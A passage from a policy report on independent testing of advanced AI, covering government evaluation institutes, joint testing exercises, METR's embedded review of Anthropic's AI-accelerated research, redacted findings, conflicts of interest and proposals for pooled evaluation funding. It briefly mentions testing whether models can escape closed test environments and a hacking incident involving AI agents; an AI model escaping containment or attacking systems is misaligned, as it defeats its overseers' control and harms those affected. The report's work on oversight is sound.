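None of this justifies withholding everything. A one-page summary could name the model, the kinds of danger tested and the overall conclusion without helping an attacker much. Developers publish their own scores, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra, so a criminal can already find out which model is most capable. When the government publishes nothing, the public loses a check on the companies' claims.

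Delaying publication would deal with many of the remaining risks. An institute could hold back its hacking results for the 90 days that software makers commonly get to repair a flaw. Some biological results would need to stay secret much longer. ABC News contrasts AI testing with American car safety tests, whose crash data the government shares with the public. The comparison is imperfect because crash data do not help anyone cause a crash, but it does show that a safety agency can publicly embarrass manufacturers and keep working with them.

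### Britain's larger budget

The UK AI Security Institute spends roughly $80 million a year, about eight times as much as the American centre, according to ABC News. It started with £100 million. The British government sets departments' budgets several years ahead, so the institute can plan a test series and hire people to maintain it more confidently than a centre that waits for Congress to fund it every year.

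Despite its funding, the institute is not legally independent. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also tries to attract AI investment to Britain. The US Commerce Department has a similar conflict because it promotes the companies its centre tests. A British minister could in principle order the institute to stop publishing, as the American government did with its centre.

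The institute also relies on developers for voluntary access. In September 2026 the US government asked companies to let American agencies test new models first. Most of the leading developers are American, and after the export controls in June they have good reason to keep their own government happy. If a company gives American agencies the full 30 days and then releases its model on schedule, the British institute can't test the model before release unless both governments test at the same time. Its results would still be useful to customers and regulators, but would come too late to affect the decision to release.

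In return, developers that want a thorough outside test may get more from the well-funded British institute than from an American centre with a small budget and no permanent director. The institute will lose that advantage if the funding gap closes.

### The EU's legal power to test

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, can legally compel developers to cooperate with its evaluations. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model to check whether it complies when the developer's documents are inconclusive, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to do the testing. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act set August 2026 as the start date for these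 powers.

The office's part in international testing has been modest. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines three joint exercises by government institutes. It reports that the office contributed to discussions and analysis in the second and ran cybersecurity tests in the third, but found no exercise in which the office designed new tests.

The office hires contractors for some of the expertise it lacks, which limits the value of its legal right to examine AI models. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million in total, covering risks such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control over AI systems. Contractors can start work faster than a public body can recruit specialists. But they may also work for the developers they are hired to assess, and they take much of their experience with them when a contract ends.

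### Designing a test and being able to run it

The three joint exercises, held in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025, involved ten members of the international network of institutes from section 1. Adan and colleagues used the published reports to record what each member did in each exercise. This gave them 29 records rather than 30, because the United States did not take part in the third exercise. They also studied twelve African evaluation projects selected from more than 200 sources. Three researchers classified each project separately and settled their disagreements by discussion.

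They separate two kinds of control. Design authority means deciding what counts as harm, which tasks to use and how to score the results. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computers, data, money and access to models that the test needs. An evaluator can have one without the other, which gives four combinations:

| | Controls the means to run the test | Depends on others for the means |
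|---|---|---|
| **Designs the test** | "Constrained independence": Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation that tested speech recognition | "Dependent innovation": AfroBench, a benchmark in 64 African languages |
| **Does not design the test** | "Execution without design": the EU AI Office | "Extractive collaboration": Kenya's AI Safety Institute |

In the February 2025 exercise, Singapore's institute tested two open-weight models in ten languages on its own platform, using more than 6,000 translated prompts. Kenyan staff judged the answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. For the July exercise, which tested AI agents, they wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore's institute supplied the scoring rules and ran the tasks. The published reports do not give Kenya a right to repeat the tests on next year's models.

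The programs that scored the agents' behaviour disagreed with human reviewers 15% to 41% of the time, depending on the scoring model. If every verdict were pass or fail, coin tosses would disagree with the reviewers half the time. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in most risk categories. India had no member institute in the exercise, and Kenya's staff, who were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili, did not control the scoring.

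A country's wealth does not fully explain whether it ran the tests. Canada is rich, but it also has no recorded test run in any of the three exercises. It translated prompts and analysed results, much as Kenya did. Singapore and Britain helped lead all three exercises and ran models in each.

The records also show that the US institute helped lead the first exercise, contributed only to the analysis of the second and missed the third. The change of government in January 2025 is an obvious possible reason, but the reports do not establish it. Adan and colleagues found no later joint exercise published by the network as of October 2026. If there have been none, the network ran three rounds of joint testing in nine months and then stopped, whereas CASP has run a round every two years since 1994.

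This evidence is limited. The report on the first exercise names only its three leaders, so seven of the 29 records are blank. Reports may also describe the leaders' work more fully than other participants' work, and they cannot show whether Canada or Kenya wanted to run models. The main tests in the first two exercises used models whose weights anyone can download, so they reveal little about how the institutes would share access to a company's secret model.

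### The case against project funding

All twelve African projects ran on temporary resources. Adan and colleagues argue that such funding can pay for a good test but not for what independent evaluation needs afterwards, such as checking new versions of a model and keeping experienced staff. None of the projects combined a permanent team, a mandate lasting several years and its own computing resources. Kenya's institute has the first two, but no documented computing resources of its own.

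IrokoBench, a benchmark in 17 African languages, drew on five short-term sources of money and computing. If a project needs all five of its supporters to renew, and each independently has an 80% chance of doing so, the chance of keeping them all is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Having several funders can make a programme safer if one can replace another, as happened at TREC when DARPA stopped paying, but not if each pays for a different thing the programme needs.

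Depending on a model provider can be worse than depending on a grant. Uhura, another African benchmark, tested OpenAI and Anthropic models through the companies' online services, using free credits from OpenAI. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI. They published independently, but a company could have cut off a later round of testing at any time. SAfriSenti, a South African project, used university computers and paid cloud services. It had no dedicated funding and relied on volunteers to label its data, but its team kept control of the design and the means to carry it out.

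Only Sunbird AI and SAfriSenti received a "high" rating for independence. Projects that controlled the design but not the means to carry it out were rated "partial" at most. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence.

Their treatment of grants also fits poorly with their argument. They count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control because the funder cannot withdraw it during the agreed period. Sunbird therefore rates "high", even though its work depends on the Hewlett Foundation renewing its grant. Sunbird would rate lower under the definition of independence in section 1, which includes the ability to continue. CASP, for example, had excellent control over its tests but lost it when its grant ran out.

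Permanent funding would not be enough either. The American centre had a standing staff and a yearly appropriation but still lost the freedom to publish. A sponsor can also keep paying a permanent body long after its tests stop being useful. Adan and colleagues therefore ask for long-term money as well as control over priorities, methods and publication.

### What a law could have prevented

On 25 June 2026, about two weeks after news of the halt to public reports, a committee of the House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill to establish the American centre in law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation, Roll Call reports. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, said that amount was not enough. He proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much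 the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

The memo from the Federation of American Scientists estimates that a centre able to test for catastrophic risks would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Much of the difficulty is security, because to study a model's weights the centre would need a building that could keep out foreign intelligence services. The memo suggests that 128 to 512 advanced chips might be enough, a tiny fraction of what developers use for training.

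The bill would authorise $20 million, but Congress would still have to vote the funds each year and could vote less. The amount is also below the $28 million that the administration requested for 2027. The memo recommends a multi-year appropriation with its own budget line, which would protect the centre better because nobody could quietly move the money to other work at NIST.

A statute would have made the centre harder to abolish or rename, but it would not necessarily have kept a director in office. Congress could give the director a fixed term, as it has at some other agencies. But the US Supreme Court has weakened limits on the president's power to dismiss officials, and even with a fixed term, the president would not have to fill a vacancy promptly.

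A legal duty to publish would have helped more. The order to stop reporting would then have conflicted with an act of Congress, and somebody could have challenged it in court. But the duty would need an exception for national security, and an administration could stretch that exception to cover everything. The Freedom of Information Act already requires agencies to release documents, with exceptions, but Protect Democracy Project did not get the testing framework even after a lawsuit and an agreement.

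The memo also proposes annual reports to Congress and an outside review after three years, but these have a similar weakness because they work only if the Commerce Department cooperates. In October 2026 Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained that the department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years, according to the House Committee on Science, Space and Technology's *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). Her party was in the minority, which made it easier for the department to ignore her.

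A better law could make a short summary of every test public automatically after 90 days, unless a court or an independent inspector agreed to extend the secrecy. The centre would also have to publish how many tests it had done and how many summaries it was withholding, so that outsiders could at least see when reporting had stopped. The summaries and counts would not reveal any test questions or methods of attack.

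Members of both parties are pressing for a stronger system. In October 2026 Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to require federal safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). They also wanted agencies to test whether models can escape from closed test environments. Obernolte is working on a broader draft that would combine the centre's statute with limits on state AI laws. This combination could win industry support but lose the votes of those who want states to keep regulating.

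Governments could also protect results by testing together. When the American and British institutes tested models jointly in 2024, each had its own record, so neither government could have suppressed the findings alone. The American request to test first makes this harder, because a British team that starts testing after a model's release has no record of what American testers found before it.

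## Outside evaluators who depend on donors and on AI companies' consent

Some organisations outside government and the AI companies test advanced AI models. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. It takes no money from the companies it studies, so it avoids the conflict of interest that arose when OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. But it needs donors to pay its staff, and it can see a company's internal records only while the company allows it.

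### Who pays METR

Donors fund METR, and it accepts no fees for its work, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story. AI companies do let it use their models for free by giving it tokens, the fragments of text they charge for when a model reads or writes them. METR uses the tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. It names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners.

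Free tokens from an AI company are a real subsidy when an evaluator uses them for research other than testing that company's own model, since tokens for that testing only give access to the product under test. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, values the tokens for other research at millions of dollars. A company could stop supplying them after an unwelcome report. The same risk applied to Uhura, an African benchmark that used free OpenAI credits.

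Gyges also traces some of METR's donations, through two other organisations, to people with a stake in Anthropic. By this account, METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at RAND, which got the money from Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Gyges says Coefficient's main funders have invested in Anthropic and its former chief executive now works there.

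### From reading reports to working inside

METR has often had to work from documents that a company chose to show it. For example, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the company's internal version of the August 2026 report. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that developers gave other evaluators limited access to model details and demanded results very quickly.

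In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in an essay on 12 September that every leading developer give such a team ongoing, "employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in some banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he supported the idea.

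Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving METR internal access. Six METR staff received company hardware, desks and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, a Japanese news report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything that bears on safety, so it wants outsiders to see the private information and report their conclusions. It also says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture.

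Anthropic and Accenture are setting up a full-service evaluation practice. Kalkar and colleagues cite the partnership as an example of developers commissioning and paying for their own evaluations, which can create conflicts of interest. Accenture could survive losing Anthropic's business, but its evaluation team would still have an incentive to please Anthropic.

Kalkar and colleagues also worry that embedding evaluators will make testing on the developers' terms seem normal and will serve developers better than the hospitals, banks and other organisations that use their models. They work for evaluation organisations, so they have a stake in who gets this work. But their concern about developers setting the terms is reasonable, because a company can ask an embedded evaluator to leave.

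### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether Anthropic's models are improving faster than before, and how much of any change comes from using AI to do the research. If AI speeds up its own development, models could become dangerous before anyone knows how to control them.

METR's study of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI. It also saw scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. But it did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models or to Anthropic's internal systems, according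 to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), so it had to rely heavily on Anthropic's own measurements.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The ratio depends a lot on the method. Other methods gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the ratio to 1.4. It may be lower with those models because Anthropic's older figures understated its earlier progress. In the example, an earlier rise of 13.6 points a year instead of 10 would lower the ratio to 1.4. Another possible reason is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

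METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times that earlier pace. Its staff did not fully agree. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be improving at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's contribution. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

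### Where Anthropic's own report differed

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research a lot, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

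METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". But METR's estimate of a doubling and Anthropic's sentence compare different things, so the estimate does not prove the sentence false. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes Anthropic as comparing the speed of its research with what it would be without AI. METR compared Anthropic's progress with the company's earlier pace. By METR's 80% guess, the extra help from AI since then is a factor of 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. The full effect would be larger, since AI was already helping a little before October 2025. The public report mainly left out the uncertainty. A reader who knew that the company's estimate was almost two, and possibly too low, would have worried more than one who read "not yet".

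The two also differed over Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but said those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Five days later Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR's reports may have influenced the decision, but the timing alone does not show that they did.

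METR published these criticisms weeks before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, which suggests that it was not afraid to embarrass the company. But the timing is weaker evidence of METR's independence than it seems, because investors may well have been pleased to learn that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before. A finding that the models were unsafe to sell would have been a much harder test.

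### What METR could not publish

Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publishing findings already threaten the independence of embedded evaluations. The terms of these evaluations have changed quickly. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the August report, Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments. Even an unused veto can influence a report, because the people writing the report know about it.

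For the November assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR could state its main conclusions, say that information had been removed, and say whether its findings depended on it, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions included an analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

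Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. This is a plausible safety reason, because knowing what speeds up research at one company could help its rivals speed up too. But the same details are trade secrets, which Anthropic would have wanted to hide even if safety were not at stake. Outsiders cannot tell which reason led to each redaction.

Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be true, but METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can therefore argue about the benchmark index but have to trust METR's judgement on the evidence that mattered most to its conclusions. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

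Redactions were a smaller problem in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, apart from exceptions noted in the text. The two studies addressed different questions, but they may reflect a general pattern. An evaluator with deeper access sees more that the company has reason to hide, so its conclusions may become better informed but harder to check.

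Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. Less confrontationally, Anthropic could show it to a second evaluator with different donors, or to a government institute. Either could then say publicly whether it agreed with METR. Anthropic could also release the redacted evidence after a year or two, when rivals would learn little from it.

### METR and the AEF-1 standard

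AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers access, resources, freedom of analysis, pay and recusal. METR's work at Anthropic seems to do fairly well on three of these. METR had far more access than most outsiders get, though it could not freely use the unreleased models. It reached conclusions the company had not, and was able to publish them. It took no pay apart from the tokens.

Limited resources are a bigger problem. METR has about 35 employees, according to Gyges, who suspects that only a small fraction work directly on evaluations. Placing six people in each of the five companies it has worked with would take 30 employees. The November assessment took about 27 person-weeks to study one question at one company. Anthropic employs thousands of people, so even a hard-working team of six will miss most of what happens there.

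METR would also find it difficult to repeat the study next year without Anthropic's help. The study has no secret questions to leak, so it avoids the contamination that affects benchmarks, but METR needs Anthropic to keep calculating the same index and sharing the same records. If Anthropic changed the index or withheld the scores of unreleased models, METR could not easily tell whether the pace had changed.

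Recusal means that evaluators stay out of work in which they have a personal interest. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that some of those employees work in the same shared research centre as METR. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that one of the lead outside investigators of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR, which investigated the incident, replied that he joined after the investigation had ended. That timing rules out a conflict with his board duties during the investigation, but a job that someone expects to get can also create a conflict of interest.

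### Friends, donors and the power to leave

Gyges argues that financial auditors with such ties would have to withdraw, and that METR's staff would be checking on their own friends or their managers' friends. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that AI research has always been a small field, and that people who have worked at the leading companies are well suited to judging their models. This is a fair reason to hire them but a weaker one for letting them evaluate close friends or a recent employer, since an organisation can have them evaluate other companies instead.

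METR's critics also disagree about which way its ties would bias it. Gyges thinks METR is too close to Anthropic to be a real check. Others distrust evaluators because of their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has funded a lot of AI safety work. They presumably expect such evaluators to exaggerate the danger. *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay written when OpenAI's o1 model was current, adds that evaluators often share funders with groups that lobby for compulsory evaluation, so the lobbying could bring the evaluators more work. It also notes that alarming results attract the most attention.

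The November finding was alarming, but Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected much acceleration, which is mild evidence that their expectations did not drive the result. According to the essay, evaluators took this money because commercial customers mostly pay for tests of problems they have now, and safety-minded donors were the ones willing to pay for tests of dangers that may appear later.

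Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that evaluators should address worries about bias by publishing as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators too. A company would then gain little from choosing a friendly evaluator. She points to METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, which explained its methods in an appendix, although METR did not share its prompts or code. In November, however, METR could not publish most of its best evidence, so this safeguard was weakest in the study for which METR had the deepest access.

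Even an evaluator with no friends at the company and no shared donors would lack legal power over it. A bank supervisor has legal authority from the government, but METR stays at Anthropic only as long as Anthropic wants it there. METR can still publish its conclusions, and Anthropic would look bad if it sent METR away after a critical report, which gives METR some leverage while the public is paying attention. METR has also acknowledged that the methods in its 2025 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review.

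### Who has to prove what

Some campaigners against extinction risk from AI object to outside evaluation altogether. They argue that a company building something so dangerous should have to prove it is safe, whereas outside testing tends to let the company carry on unless somebody else proves its model is dangerous. Outside testing may also reassure politicians who would otherwise have passed stricter laws.

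The same evidence can lead to opposite decisions depending on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a model misbehaves in none of 300 test runs. As section 1 explained, its failure rate could still be 1%. The company can release the model if the rule is that testers must have found no fault, but not if the company must first show that failures are rarer than one in a million.

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows how the burden of providing evidence can shift from a company to its outside evaluator. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only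 this evidence. It agreed because its own tests, and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field, supported the conclusion.

Anthropic had failed to make its case, and METR had in effect made it for the company. METR had little choice, since it believed the model was not dangerous and suggesting otherwise would have been misleading. A regulator could have accepted the conclusion and still refused to approve the model until Anthropic supplied proper evidence.

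Some people who favour evaluation reply that a law requiring proof of safety would need somebody who could judge the proof. From 1938, American law required drug companies to show that new drugs were safe, and from 1962 it also required them to show that the drugs worked, so the burden moved in stages as regulators gained powers and methods. In July 2026, Illinois passed a law that will require large AI developers to have annual independent audits of catastrophic risk, starting in 2028. Without organisations like METR, there might be few people qualified to carry out these audits.

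Cotra argues that nobody is ready to verify safety claims, because companies' claims are too vague to confirm or disprove and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. She wants outside investigators to produce much more evidence, which could lead to industry-wide standards. She also thinks companies should keep slowing down voluntarily where safety requires it. Her view is compatible with putting the burden on developers, but disagreement remains about what should happen while the evidence accumulates, because companies keep releasing models.

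*The AI Eval Political Economy* warns that evaluations without consequences can make this worse. Each time a company releases a model despite worrying results and no disaster follows, the next worrying results become easier to ignore. The essay suggests that evaluations should end in a clear recommendation, from "don't release this at all" to release without limits. People could later check whether the evaluators had been right. But a recommendation against release is the finding most likely to make a company withdraw an evaluator's access, so an evaluator that depends on the company's consent has a strong reason not to make one.

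## Proposals for compulsory pooled funding

METR depends on donors for money and on companies for access. A law could provide both by making AI companies pay for evaluations and cooperate with them. Kalkar and colleagues propose such a law, under which companies would pay into a shared fund but could not choose their evaluators. Two similar proposals rely on companies joining voluntarily. The United States already collects compulsory fees from public companies and drug makers, with mixed results.

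### How credit ratings failed

In an issuer-pays arrangement, the party being evaluated chooses and pays its evaluator. The best-known failure is the rating of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank would bundle thousands of home loans into a security, which paid investors out of the borrowers' repayments. Few investors could check the loans, so they relied on a grade from a credit rating agency, where AAA was the safest. The bank paid for the grade. If one agency refused to give AAA, the bank could go to another that would, as Kalkar and colleagues recount. When the housing market collapsed, securities with top grades lost much of their value.

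Shopping around inflates grades even if every agency is honest. Suppose each agency has an independent 20% chance of mistakenly giving a risky security AAA. A bank that can try three agencies has a 1 − 0.8³ chance, or about 49%, of getting at least one AAA. Meta gained a similar advantage by testing 27 private versions on Arena. The agencies also learn that strict grading loses them business to more lenient agencies, because their customers are the banks and not the investors who would prefer strict grading.

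AI developers now mostly choose and pay for their own evaluations too. They have less room to shop around than the banks did, because there are few qualified evaluators. But an inflated safety rating could go unnoticed for longer than an inflated credit rating, since bad loans default within a few years, while a dangerous AI model may do no visible harm until somebody misuses it.

### Three ways to separate payment from choice

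The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers. Companies would opt in and pay a fee.

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggest that leading companies each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this contribution at $10 million to $50 million per company. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would provide the initial funding, and donors could add more.

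Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fee to fund independent verification organisations, which are licensed outside bodies that check whether an AI system meets stated safety requirements.

| | Clearinghouse (Federation of American Scientists) | AI Assessment Fund (Koivula and Tlaie) | Fund administrator (Kalkar and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Must companies pay?** | No, they opt in | No | Yes, by law |
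| **Who collects?** | A federal clearinghouse | An independent non-profit | An administrator with its own governance, inside the licensing body |
| **Who assigns evaluators?** | The clearinghouse | The fund | An independently selected committee |
| **Who receives the money?** | Accredited auditing firms | Assessors who meet the fund's criteria | Licensed verification organisations |
| **Who oversees?** | The federal government | The non-profit, with input from industry and civil society | A public body approves fees and budget, and auditors check the accounts |

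Both voluntary designs let a company stay out if it expects a bad result. Koivula and Tlaie take their inspiration from Germany, where more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers after a boiler explosion at a brewery killed someone in 1865. Boiler owners had a strong reason to join, because an explosion would wreck their own buildings. An AI developer may bear only a small part of the harm its model causes, so it has less reason to pay for inspection.

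Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, evaluators would bid for each job by submitting a test plan. The committee would first reject bids that were technically inadequate or insecure, then compare the prices of the rest. A company could object that its evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but could not pick a replacement. The administrator would pay in stages as the evaluator completed the work, and would not pay more for a favourable result or for finding extra failures.

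The administrator would divide the fund into five accounts:

- Core verification pays for the evaluations themselves.
- A protected reserve pays for repeat tests, investigations of incidents and second opinions. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator can veto this work.
- Shared methods and new entrants covers training, reusable test methods and grants for new evaluators.
- Public reporting pays for publishing combined findings.
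- Administration and oversight covers security, appeals, financial audits and the assignment of work.

The reserve could, for example, pay a second evaluator to examine the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's study. The methods account could pay for renewing the tests, which short grants rarely cover. But Kalkar and colleagues do not propose how to divide the money among the five accounts. If developers release more models than expected, an administrator may be tempted to pay for that year's evaluations with money meant for new methods, which would gradually make the tests obsolete.

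The plan also includes an arbitration authority, which would make binding decisions when a company refused to hand over information. If the evaluator still did not get the information, it could report insufficient evidence, so the company could not pass by withholding information. The developer would therefore bear more of the burden of proof than METR could impose when it supplied evidence missing from Anthropic's February risk report.

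### Audit and drug-review fees

Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors. Public companies must pay the PCAOB a yearly fee that rises with their market value. Its budget was about $400 million in 2025.

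The PCAOB is good evidence that a government can collect a fee from thousands of companies every year. It is weaker evidence that pooled evaluation would work, because the fee pays only for overseeing auditors, and companies still choose and pay the auditors themselves.

The PCAOB's inspection plans also leaked, despite its reliable funding. Former staff who had joined KPMG, a large auditing firm, helped it obtain confidential lists of the audits the board intended to inspect. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI fund would face the same risk whenever an evaluator's employee took a job with a developer.

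Drug-review fees come closer to what Kalkar and colleagues want. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies help pay the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their drugs. In fiscal 2026 the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million. A company cannot take a rejected drug to a more lenient American regulator. But companies run and pay for their own clinical trials, so the fee pays for an independent review of the evidence but not for independent testing.

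The fees helped the FDA hire reviewers and decide faster. But Congress has to renew them every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates with the industry over targets such as review deadlines. Critics argue that these deadlines push reviewers to hurry. Although no single company has a say over who reviews its drug, the industry can influence the terms the FDA works under.

### The Health Effects Institute

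The Health Effects Institute has studied the health effects of air pollution since 1980, with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and vehicle makers. Its industry sponsors contribute voluntarily, and its *Annual Report 2025* names 19 of them, including Ford, Toyota and Volkswagen. One committee chooses and oversees the research, and another reviews the results. Kalkar and colleagues point out that both work independently of the sponsors and of each other. According to the institute, its first chair was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor, who led the board until 2001.

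The institute's best-known project was a check on two studies that linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths. One of them, the Harvard Six Cities Study, had followed more than 8,000 adults for 14 to 16 years. Both were part of the scientific basis for federal air standards in 1997, which would be expensive for industry. Harvard had promised participants confidentiality and would not release the raw data. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Prevailing winds* describes protesters from an industry-backed group, dressed in lab coats, demanding the data when one of the researchers came to testify to Congress.

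The EPA, industry and campaign groups all called for an independent reanalysis, and the Health Effects Institute organised one under Daniel Krewski. The institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* describes the work. Krewski's team first compared a sample of the data with the original records and tried to reproduce the published numbers. For the Six Cities Study, they found two wrong dates of death among 250 participants and an error rate of about 6% in the records of exposure to dust and fumes at work. They then tested whether the findings held up under different statistical models.

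The findings largely held up. The team also found that people with more education seemed to face a lower risk from polluted air, and that sulphur dioxide was associated with deaths as well.

The reanalysis gave regulators firmer evidence but did not satisfy every critic. The Fox News opinion article *The EPA's Secret Science* objected that untrained volunteers had collected the data for the other study, by the American Cancer Society, and that nobody had verified the answers. This was a fair objection, and no reanalysis could fix the problem. Politicians also kept attacking the Six Cities Study because its data were confidential. Harvard Magazine's *Air quality’s critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* reports that Harvard researchers revisited and reaffirmed the Six Cities Study 25 years after its publication.

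The Health Effects Institute has also corrected its own research. In 2002, scientists found a problem with a statistical model used in one of its major studies, and the institute published revised results with commentaries from special panels.

An institute of this kind could examine confidential evidence from an AI company. The case for its independence would be strongest if the company and its critics agreed on the institute before they knew what it would find, as the two sides did over air pollution. But an AI company would have more to lose from a single bad finding than a carmaker has from a pollution study, which does not decide whether that carmaker can sell its next model. The AI company would therefore have more reason to stop contributing.

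The institute is now short of money and, judging by its accounts, government seems to have been a less reliable funder than industry. In the year to June 2025, revenue from the EPA's grant for its main programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. Some of the fall in grant revenue may reflect when the institute did the work rather than a cut in the grant. The EPA also paid $5.1 million for separate energy research, more than twice as much as the year before, so total revenue rose slightly. But the institute spent $2.5 million more than it received, and its net assets fell to $5.9 million, from $10.6 million two years earlier. It could run a deficit of that size for only a little over two more years.

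The EPA's own budget has been uncertain. EDGI's *Burning Down the EPA* (2025), a report by critics of the agency's leadership, describes a proposal to cut the agency's funding by 54.4%. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency FY2026 Appropriations* (2026) reports that Congress instead provided $8.82 billion for 2026, about twice what the proposal would have left. The Health Effects Institute (2026) was still operating in November 2026 and inviting applications for three-year research awards.

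### What the new laws require

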